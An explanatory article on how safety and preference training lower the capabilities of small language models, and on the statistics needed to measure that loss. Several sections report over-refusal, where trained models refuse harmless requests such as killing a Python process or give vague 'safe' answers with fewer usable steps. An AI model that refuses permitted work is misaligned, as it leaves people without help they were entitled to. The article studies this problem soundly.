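# Capability costs of safety and preference training in small and on-device language models

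## What safety and preference training change in a small model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. Small language models have roughly one to eight billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, while the strongest models need data centres. Developers rarely release a model that can only continue a text. They add preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better, and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Either kind of training can lower the model's scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Researchers call this capability cost the alignment tax or the safety tax.

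### Why small models run on devices, and what limits them there

Running a model locally keeps private text on the phone, lets the model work offline, avoids network delays, and means the vendor pays for fewer servers. Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) list these benefits in *Sustainability Is Not Linear* and measure the drawbacks on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, using eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

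Memory is the first obstacle. The weights of a three-billion-parameter model take about 6 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits. A running model also keeps a cache of intermediate values, which grows with the length of the text. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists 8 GB of memory for an iPhone 16 Pro and 12 GB for a Galaxy S24 Ultra, but the operating system and other apps use some of it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones now support models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits. Larger models can still load. All eight models that Ehsani and colleagues tried at 4 bits ran, though some were too slow to be much use.

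The slowness comes mostly from moving data. A model writes one token at a time, and the processor has to fetch the weights from memory for each one. *MNN-AECS* (2025) puts this traffic at up to 1–3 GB per token for typical mobile models, even with compressed weights. On the Galaxy S25 Ultra, models of up to about 3 billion parameters answered fast enough for conversation, while the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models took well over ten seconds to produce at most 100 tokens. The larger models also used more energy, with one summary taking more than 300 joules on the 9-billion-parameter model and about 50 on the smallest. Phones also slow down to stay cool, and *EnerInfer* (2026) gives 42°C as the limit for the back of a phone. When Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly, the iPhone lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs.

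All this makes a loss of capability harder to make up for. A developer whose server model loses a few points can switch to a bigger one, but a developer whose model runs on a phone may have no bigger one to switch to. Apple partly addresses this in its 2026 models by offering, alongside an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, one with 20 billion parameters that activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

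### The usual order of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and acquires most of its knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Preference training comes next, then safety training, and finally compression, which shrinks the weights to fit the device.

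In practice, developers often mix safety examples into the SFT and preference data instead of training on them in a separate stage. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected one set of preferences about helpfulness and another about harm, and trained on the mixture. Developers can also compress a model during training. Apple (2025) describes the full sequence for an earlier 3-billion-parameter phone model. Apple pretrained the model on about 14 trillion tokens, repeating the last tenth under the guidance of a larger model, and then applied SFT and preference training. It next compressed the model to 2 bits per weight through a shorter run of the same training stages, and trained small add-on matrices to recover some of the lost quality. The weights on the phone are therefore quite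 different from those that preference training first produced.

### How the training methods work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked car, and the example answer is a refusal that suggests calling the neighbour. Training raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This gives the model an answer to copy, but no information about which other answers would be worse.

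Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that information. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the standard recipe. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next, people ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If labellers prefer the summary of an email that mentions the deadline, the reward model should give that summary the higher number. In the last step the language model writes its own answers and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. The usual objective is

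$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Without it the model could wander into text on which the reward model's scores mean nothing.

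Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model and of the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the objective above has an exact solution in which the reward can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities. That leaves a loss over plain pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

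$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first fraction compares how likely the preferred answer is now with how likely it was before training. The second does the same for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability of ranking the pair correctly. At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the log-probability of a polite refusal by 2 and lowers that of a harmful answer by 3, with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket equals 0.5, $\sigma$ gives 0.62, and the loss drops to 0.47. With a larger $\beta$, smaller changes in log-probability give the same loss,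 so the model stays closer to where it began.

Two features of this loss matter for capability. First, it depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. Second, it compares the new model with the old one only on the answers in the preference data. If those answers are all about weapons and fraud, the loss does not measure whether the model can still do long division.

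LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains two thin matrices for each large weight matrix it adapts, adding their product to that matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two matrices of a rank-8 LoRA have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. A phone can therefore hold one model and several small adapters, such as one for summaries and another for rewriting. An adapter can still change the model's behaviour, because every answer is computed with the added matrices as well as the original weights.

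In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher's outputs or token probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", an SFT example contains only "Canberra". A teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%, and the student trains to match the full distribution, which carries more information per token. The teacher can also be the same model with a prompt added. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes training a model without a prompt to match its own probabilities when given a long prompt of example conversations.

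Compression mostly means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 2 bits, a weight can take only four values. Apple used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scale factor. With a factor of 0.1, a weight of 0.062 becomes 0.05. Developers can round the weights after training or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Meta did both for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights, neurons or whole layers. A 32-layer model might lose four layers and then need further training to recover lost performance.

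### Capability cost and its baseline

Capability cost is the score before training minus the score after it on the same tests, so a positive number is a loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on 10,000 safety examples. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. StrongReject consists of harmful requests, and higher scores here mean safer answers.

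| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 71.07 | 67.28 | 56.59 |
| After SFT | 70.00 | 57.12 | 97.27 |
| After DPO | 66.21 | 41.22 | 97.66 |
| After DPO with general data mixed in | 71.36 | 64.51 | 57.28 |

SFT lowers the MMLU score by about 1 point, which may be within statistical error, and the IFEval score by about 10. DPO lowers them by about 5 and 26. The size of the capability loss therefore depends on the tests chosen, and a developer who ran only MMLU would have missed most of it.

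In the bottom row, nearly all of the capability loss is gone, but so is nearly all of the safety gain, shown in the last column. Two methods are comparable only if they make the model equally safe, so *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines capability loss at a fixed safety target, starting from a stated reference state.

The reference state can also change the answer. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 30 on a maths test after pretraining, 50 after instruction tuning, 80 after training to write out long intermediate reasoning, and 72 after subsequent safety training. The final score is 8 points lower than the reasoning model's, but 22 points higher than the instruction-tuned model's and 42 points higher than the base model's. Only the comparison with the reasoning model isolates the effect of safety training.

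Published work does not always distinguish between these baselines. Ouyang and colleagues measured losses against GPT-3, a pretrained model, which is a suitable baseline for measuring the total capability loss from all later training. Sun and colleagues use the pretrained model as the baseline in their formula, but the baselines in their tables are models that developers had already instruction-tuned and probably given some safety training. The possible baselines differ even more for reasoning models, because developers build them on finished chat models, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Their survey also defines the safety tax as something that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause, but this should be tested by experiment, because fine-tuning could leave capability unchanged or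 improve it.

If the score before safety training comes from a 16-bit model and the score after it comes from a model compressed to 4 bits, the difference includes the effect of rounding as well as the effect of safety training.

### Lost ability, over-refusal and damaged fluency

A model can score lower after this training for different reasons. It may have lost an ability, so that it attempts a sum it used to get right and now gets it wrong. Sun and colleagues test one possible explanation, interference, in which the weight changes that make refusals more likely overlap with directions that support other skills, so changing one also changes the other. They say interference is one of several causes, and name badly calibrated refusal as another.

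Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process because the question mentions killing, even though it may still know the answer. Bai and colleagues also describe a milder form, in which the model gives a "safe" reply that doesn't provide what the person needed. Automatic tests count both as wrong answers, so over-refusal can look like lost ability unless somebody reads the outputs. Over-refusal and lost ability also need different remedies, since more maths data will not help a model that refuses problems it can already solve.

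Damaged fluency appears as repetition, stock phrases or outright nonsense. In the extreme case, Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed the part of their loss that gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Bai and colleagues describe a subtler change, in which reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer ways of answering. A rigidly formatted test may then offer only answers that the model would hardly ever write. The steep IFEval losses in the table could involve any of these faults, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

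### Where the question came from

The link with model size goes back to experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reported that a long prompt of polite, helpful conversations, without any RLHF, made small models worse at coding but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it. Ouyang and colleagues then found that RLHF lowered scores on some reading and translation tests, and that mixing in pretraining updates removed much of the loss. A month later, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF reduced the accuracy of their smaller models, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions without worked examples and stayed level on questions with them. A footnote in their paper, which later citations tend to omit, cautions that the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models,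 so the small models were training on answers unlike their own, and this may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

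## Measuring a capability loss in a small model

Most reported losses from safety and preference training are a few points on a benchmark. A score can also move by that much when the model's ability hasn't changed, so the order of work matters. The baseline is fixed first, then the tests, then the scoring rule, followed by training with several random seeds, computing the error, and stating a verdict. Someone who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the scores can often find one that shows no loss.

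### The baseline

Besides the right reference model and the same precision, a fair baseline needs the same prompts and software. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. One model can therefore give different answers on different hardware, or in different batches of requests, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. The paper cites accuracy shifts of up to 9% for reasoning models from this cause alone.

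An easy precaution is to run the baseline twice and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test in its design. If the procedure finds a "loss" between two runs of the same model, the procedure is at fault. Some variation in scores is normal, though, when the model samples its answers. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1 to 3 points across five runs each of Qwen3-8B and two models trained from it, on the same 200 tasks at temperature 0.5. A 2-point gap between two single runs of that kind is therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

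### Tests with room to fall

A model that knows nothing still scores about 25% on a four-option test. This floor hides losses, because a model at 28% has only 3 points to lose. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. Its expected score is $k + (1-k)\times\text{chance}$, and solving for $k$ gives the usual correction:

$$k = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

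If a small model drops from 31% to 28% on a four-option test and a large one drops from 80% to 77%, both lose 3 points. After correction for guessing, the small model's score halves from 8% to 4%, while the large model's falls from 73% to 69%. Raw points can therefore make small models look more robust than they are. However, the correction adds no information, because dividing by 0.75 increases the error by the same factor as the loss. A model scoring near chance therefore needs an easier test.

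The chance score on a test can be higher than one divided by the number of options if one answer is correct more often than the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used a logic test with three possible answers, one of which is correct about two thirds of the time. A model that always gives that answer scores 67%. They therefore averaged the accuracy over the three answer classes, so that such a model scores 33%.

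A score well below chance usually has a cause other than missing knowledge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B scored 19.28% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option school science questions, and 42.12% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. The tests had 389 and 1,600 questions, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for either score. The researchers extracted answers by pattern matching and warn that small differences in format could make them underestimate performance, which is the most likely explanation. After fine-tuning on ARC, the same model reached 68.64%. If safety training had been applied to the original model, ARC could have shown almost no capability loss, and the training might have looked like an improvement if it taught the model to answer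 in the expected format.

Noise also varies by test. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares 25 models of 1 billion parameters, each pretrained on a different data mix. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, changed little between checkpoints but also differed little between models. Scores on the harder part of ARC were noisy but separated the models well. In ten more 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and data order, the noise from those differences closely tracked how much a single run's score varied over its last few checkpoints. A developer who has saved those checkpoints can therefore estimate the noise without training again, at least in pretraining. Whether this works for a short safety-training run is an open question.

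### Prompts that only look harmful

Ordinary ability tests mostly miss over-refusal, since few questions about algebra or enzymes resemble a dangerous request. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue more generally in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that researchers usually measure safety on dangerous prompts and usefulness on a separate set of harmless prompts, which rarely trigger a refusal. A loss on the harmless set reflects side effects such as forgetting.

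The remedy is to add prompts that look suspicious but are harmless, like the question about killing a Python process. XSTest contains 250 of these, along with 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that never refuses anything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. OR-Bench takes the same approach and has a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are closer to the boundary between harmless and unsafe.

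Counting refusals is useful but can miss much of the capability loss. Yoon and colleagues took safety-trained models of 27 to 72 billion parameters, made a copy of each with its refusal mechanism removed, and had GPT-5-mini judge which version's answer was more helpful. On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals explained most of the judge's preference for the unaligned copies. On XSTest and OR-Bench, the gap in refusal rates was much smaller than the gap in the judge's preferences. When both versions answered, the safety-trained one tended to give fewer usable steps and cover less material.

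Their one experiment on a small model also has the cleanest baseline. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples, then gave one copy 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other 20,000 English safety examples. On suspicious-looking prompts in English, the judge found the copy without safety data more helpful 57.9% of the time. The figure averaged 41.6% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, so the safety data seems to have reduced helpfulness less in languages it didn't cover. Among the larger models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 had greater losses outside English. A developer who ships in several languages has to run this test in each of them.

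### Checking capability alongside safety

Capability losses have to be compared at equal safety, so an error in the safety score spoils the comparison too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found one way such an error can arise. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks such as school maths and science questions, then gave each model 1,840 harmful requests and scored the replies with a guard model, Llama Guard 3.

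Fine-tuning on ARC and BoolQ trained the models to answer in a single letter or word, and the Qwen models began answering harmful requests the same way. A model asked for help with a crime might reply "C". Llama Guard marked many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no help with a crime. The measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.01% before fine-tuning to 48.74% for the most accurate ARC-trained Qwen3-4B, and from 6.80% to 35.76% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute the large swings on these datasets to incoherent answers and an unreliable judge, so the apparent loss of safety was largely a loss of the ability to answer in sentences.

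The opposite error can also occur. A judge that checks only whether the model complied may count a garbled answer as a refusal, in which case damage from safety training raises the safety score.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the perplexity of the answers to safety prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, and it tends to be high for incoherent writing. A model stuck repeating one phrase can still score well because its output is very predictable, so someone also has to read a sample of the answers.

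The choice of safety test can also change the conclusion. After fine-tuning on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench but less safe on those in BeaverTails-Intent. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful often fell during training on general instructions, while compliance as measured by a second judge rose. The before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same prompts and judge throughout, with task accuracy and some measure of coherence reported beside the safety score.

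### The scoring rule

A program extracts the answer from a model's output before the answer is scored. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only this program for one model on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems. The score rose from 0.232 to 0.566, though the model's output was identical. This was only one model on one task, but the effect was larger than any that Singh measured from compression.

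Preference training changes how a model phrases its answers, which can easily be mistaken for a capability loss. If the answer extractor accepts only a bare number, a model that has learned to explain its answers will appear to have gotten worse at arithmetic. It helps to score every answer twice, once strictly and once for meaning, and to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. These scoring rules have to be settled before the main run.

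Judge models add their own noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that a judge's verdicts still change between identical runs, even with its version fixed and its temperature set to zero. Switching judges has a larger effect. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 18% of model pairs in opposite orders on one benchmark. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in tests on safety and ideology when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. A developer who relies on a judge should run it a few times on the same outputs and try a second judge from another company.

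### Several seeds

A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any LoRA matrices, so the same recipe produces a different model when the seed changes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent several weeks building new training data to improve their models' accuracy on Greek reasoning questions before they retrained one recipe, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain.

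Their models have 21 to 36 billion parameters in total, with about 4 billion active per token, so the exact figure may not apply to an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. Even so, the low run shows how large seed noise can be. It failed to write the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% for the other two, and its logic score dropped by about 20 points. A developer who trained only that run would have reported a serious capability loss.

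For comparing two recipes, the number of seeds needed for each is roughly

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ the difference to detect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of finding a real difference. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, a 6.3-point effect needs 11 seeds per recipe. A 2-point effect would need about 100, which hardly anyone can afford. The practical options are a less noisy test or a more modest claim.

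Adding more test questions gives a more precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't show how another model trained with the same recipe would score.

### The error from a limited set of questions

Questions are a sample too. The standard error of a score, meaning its typical distance from what an endless supply of similar questions would show, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

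for a share $p$ of correct answers on $n$ questions. GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has 198. At 40% accuracy the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 198}$, or 3.5 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 4.9 points, and the conventional 5% threshold requires 1.96 times that. The two scores must differ by about 10 points before anyone can tell them apart.

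Small capability losses are hard to measure with mathematics contests because the contests have few problems. The AIME, which is often used to test reasoning models, has 30 problems a year, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

The same arithmetic in reverse gives the number of questions a study needs. To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, a comparison of two independent runs near 50% accuracy needs

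$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

questions per model. For a drop $\delta$ of 2 points that is $7.84 \times 0.5 / 0.0004$, or about 9,800. Few benchmarks are that large.

Pairing reduces the number a great deal. If both models answer the same questions, their scores share the luck of which questions the test contains, and that part cancels. Suppose 198 questions give these results before and after safety training:

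| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 59 | 20 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 109 |

The score falls from 79 correct to 69, a drop of 5.1 points. With $b$ newly wrong answers and $c$ newly right ones, the standard error of the drop is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which comes to 2.7 points, little more than half the 4.9 points for unpaired runs. The 95% interval for the loss still runs from −0.3 to 10.4 points, so this result falls just short of the usual threshold. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which looks only at the 30 answers that changed and asks how often a fair coin would land at least 20 of them on the losing side. The answer is 4.9%. By a two-sided test it is 9.9%. A one-sided test is reasonable for someone who is only looking for losses, provided they chose it before seeing the data.

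Pairing helps more when the two models are more alike. Kübler and colleagues report that about 10% of answers typically change between right and wrong when a model is compressed. At that flip rate, ignoring the pairing overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2, and using it cuts the number of questions needed from 9,800 to roughly 2,000. With results pooled over several benchmarks, they could show that a loss of only 0.79 points on Llama-3.1-8B was real. For pairs of different models, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb that amounts to halving the requirement, to about 4,900. A model before and after safety training probably lies somewhere between these cases, and a small pilot would show where. Pairing requires both models' results on every question, so it can't be used with a baseline score copied from another paper.

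Averaging several answers to each question also helps when the model samples its answers. In a paired comparison on 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest loss detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5 (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Wang found that in paired comparisons, answer sampling usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

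Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce variance, unless that is the setting under study. In one of his examples, with true-or-false questions of evenly spread difficulty, the total variance at temperature zero is the same as for a single sampled answer. However, all of that variance now comes from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. A phone model that will run at temperature zero should still be tested at that setting.

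The formulas so far treat questions as independent, but in many tests they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage can get many answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Translated tests have the same problem, since one maths question in ten languages is closer to one independent question than to ten.

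Running many benchmarks also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and no real loss, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 40%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

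### The verdict

A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a loss, though it is often read that way. On a 30-question test, a model could give five newly wrong answers and no newly right ones, a drop of 17 points, and the difference would not be significant in a two-sided test. To claim that safety training did no harm, a developer has to set in advance the largest loss that would count as negligible and show that the actual loss is smaller.

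The standard method is an equivalence test called TOST (two one-sided tests). One test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain that large. Both succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the margin. A difference can be statistically significant and still pass. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages but passed an equivalence test at ±10 points, because the gaps were at most 4.8 points. Whether 10 points is a sensible margin depends on how the model will be used.

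Singh used public results for compressed models to calculate how many questions such a test needs. The number depends on churn, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and barely on difficulty. For a margin $m$ and churn $d$, Singh's formula for the number of questions is $n = (1.645 + 0.84)^2\, d / m^2$.

| Test | Typical churn | Questions to rule out a 2-point loss | Questions to show a change within ±2 points |
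|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | about 1,110 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

The third column holds Singh's counts, which the paper presents as enough for 80% power on the full equivalence claim. But the formula gives 80% power to each one-sided test separately, and when the true change is zero, both tests succeed only about 60% of the time. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula raises the power for the pair to 80% and gives the counts in the last column. The third column is often the relevant one for the alignment tax, since few developers need to show that safety training didn't improve their model's capabilities.

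All the counts assume a true change of zero. If safety training lowers the true score by 1 point, ruling out a 2-point loss takes four times as many questions. The counts also assume that safety training changes as many answers as compression does, and it may well change more. Even if both assumptions hold, IFEval's 541 prompts are too few to rule out a 2-point loss, and GPQA Diamond's 198 questions can only rule out losses of about 4 points or more.

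A test often can't determine whether a model has lost capability. Among 1,398 public comparisons involving older compressed models, Singh could show equivalence within 2 points for 4.9% and a difference for 26.5%, but neither for the remaining two thirds or more. Equal scores can also hide changes in which questions a model answers correctly, as they did in 128 of the 145 comparisons in the full collection with exactly the same score before and after. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a numerical margin beforehand.

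### Yuan's study of a 4-billion-parameter model

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) follows nearly all of these steps. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO on 549 pairs of answers about American company filings. In most pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy with the figures and dates removed. The other pairs taught the model to pick the right software tool. LoRA adapters changed only 8 of the model's 32 layers, and an extra loss term trained the model on the preferred answers to keep them from becoming less likely.

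The baseline was the SFT model from which all the DPO runs started, scored on the same questions with the same program. Yuan wrote three tests of 160 questions each. In the first, the model must extract a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date from a passage. In the second, it must write a tool call in JSON, a structured data format. In the third, called router, it must reply with one of five labels for the type of query and nothing else.

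Before the main run, Yuan set the margin at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions. Yuan trained with eight seeds. A task passed if its 90% intervals, one calculated across seeds and one across questions, both fell inside the margin and at least seven of the eight seeds were individually within 5 points.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, seeds | 90% interval, questions | Equivalent within ±5? |
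|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Router | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

The JSON result shows why both intervals are useful. Across seeds, the loss looks well under 5 points. But the 45 wrong answers that appeared after training fell on only 17 questions, and 28 of them came from just five questions. A different set of questions might have included more like these, and the interval across questions allows for that. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is real, though probably small.

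On the router test, losses ranged from 17 to 45 points across seeds, so a single run would have given a poor idea of the damage. The average loss also looks milder than it was, because always giving the same label would score 20%. After correction for chance, the drop is about 38 points. Some errors were invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. These peaked at 20% of answers partway through training and fell to 11% by the end, while answers with a valid but wrong label kept rising, from 15% early in training to 26%. A scorer that forgave bad formatting would have recovered some, but not most, of the loss.

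On the extraction task, most of the apparent loss came from a change in answer format. Partway through training, the model had mostly begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Strict matching against the key gave an average score of 0.616, while accepting either form gave 0.988. Under the strict rule, this false loss would have been about as large as the real one on the router test at the same stage. Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot and settled on the more lenient rule before the main run. Whether the format change is harmless depends on the product, because a program that looks for the string "Item 1" would fail on the new answers.

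Yuan discloses some weaknesses in the preregistration. Two of the eight seeds repeat the pilot runs, although the other six alone lead to the same verdicts. Outsiders also cannot confirm the dates on the plans, because the repository became public only in October 2026.

Yuan suggests that scores fell most on the router test because its terse labels differ most from the long answers the training rewarded, but three tasks are too few to establish this. Extraction may have held up partly because its questions often involve the same companies and filing sections as the training pairs. The preference pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, and they contained no refusals, so the 30-point loss is evidence about preference training, not safety training. The study tested only one model size, so it is unclear whether a larger model would have lost less.

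## How much small models lose compared with larger ones

In two Anthropic papers, from 2021 and 2022, alignment made small models somewhat less capable but left large ones unharmed or even improved them. Canale's table of published trends by model size includes no result in which the capability loss grew with size, but the table is short and its size trends come from the same two papers. One of those papers also found a loss on Lambada, a word-prediction test, that did not depend on size.

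Several newer studies provide a better test by putting models of different sizes through the same safety training. Their results differ considerably. One harsh recipe lowered the small model's maths scores far more than the large one's, while two gentler recipes changed average reasoning scores by no more than about 3 points at any size.

### The same refusals at 7B and 32B

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the same safety training to two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B (B stands for billion parameters). Both are Qwen2.5 chat models that were trained to reason on about 1,000 worked examples. The safety dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs 1,000 harmful requests with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a flat refusal. Xie and colleagues used SFT to update all the weights over five passes through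 this data, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). They mainly studied a way of rewriting such refusals before training, but their results for the unmodified refusals allow a nearly ideal comparison of model sizes.

The two models ended up about equally safe. Their average scores on three safety tests rose from 38.3 to 99.5 at 7B and from 27.6 to 97.0 at 32B, and on a fourth test both gave harmful answers to only about 1% of requests. Three ability tests are common to both models:

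| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (500 questions) | 81.4 | 10.2 | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K (1,319 questions) | 81.0 | 26.6 | 94.1 | 58.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 39.9 | 25.8 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

The paper also gives overall averages, but they aren't comparable, because the fourth test was MMLU-Pro at 7B and AIME at 32B.

The smaller model clearly lost more on the two maths tests. It dropped 71 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while the 32B model dropped 18. On GSM8K, it dropped 54 points against the 32B model's 36. The limited number of questions accounts for only a few points of these differences.

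On GPQA, the 32B model lost more points than the 7B model (25 versus 14), but the 7B model lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy. On these four-option questions, the 7B model fell from 14.9 points above chance to 0.8, a loss of about 95%, while the 32B model fell from 35.1 to 10.4, a loss of about 70%. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because each score has a standard error of more than 3 points and the gap between 95% and 70% is roughly as large as its own standard error.

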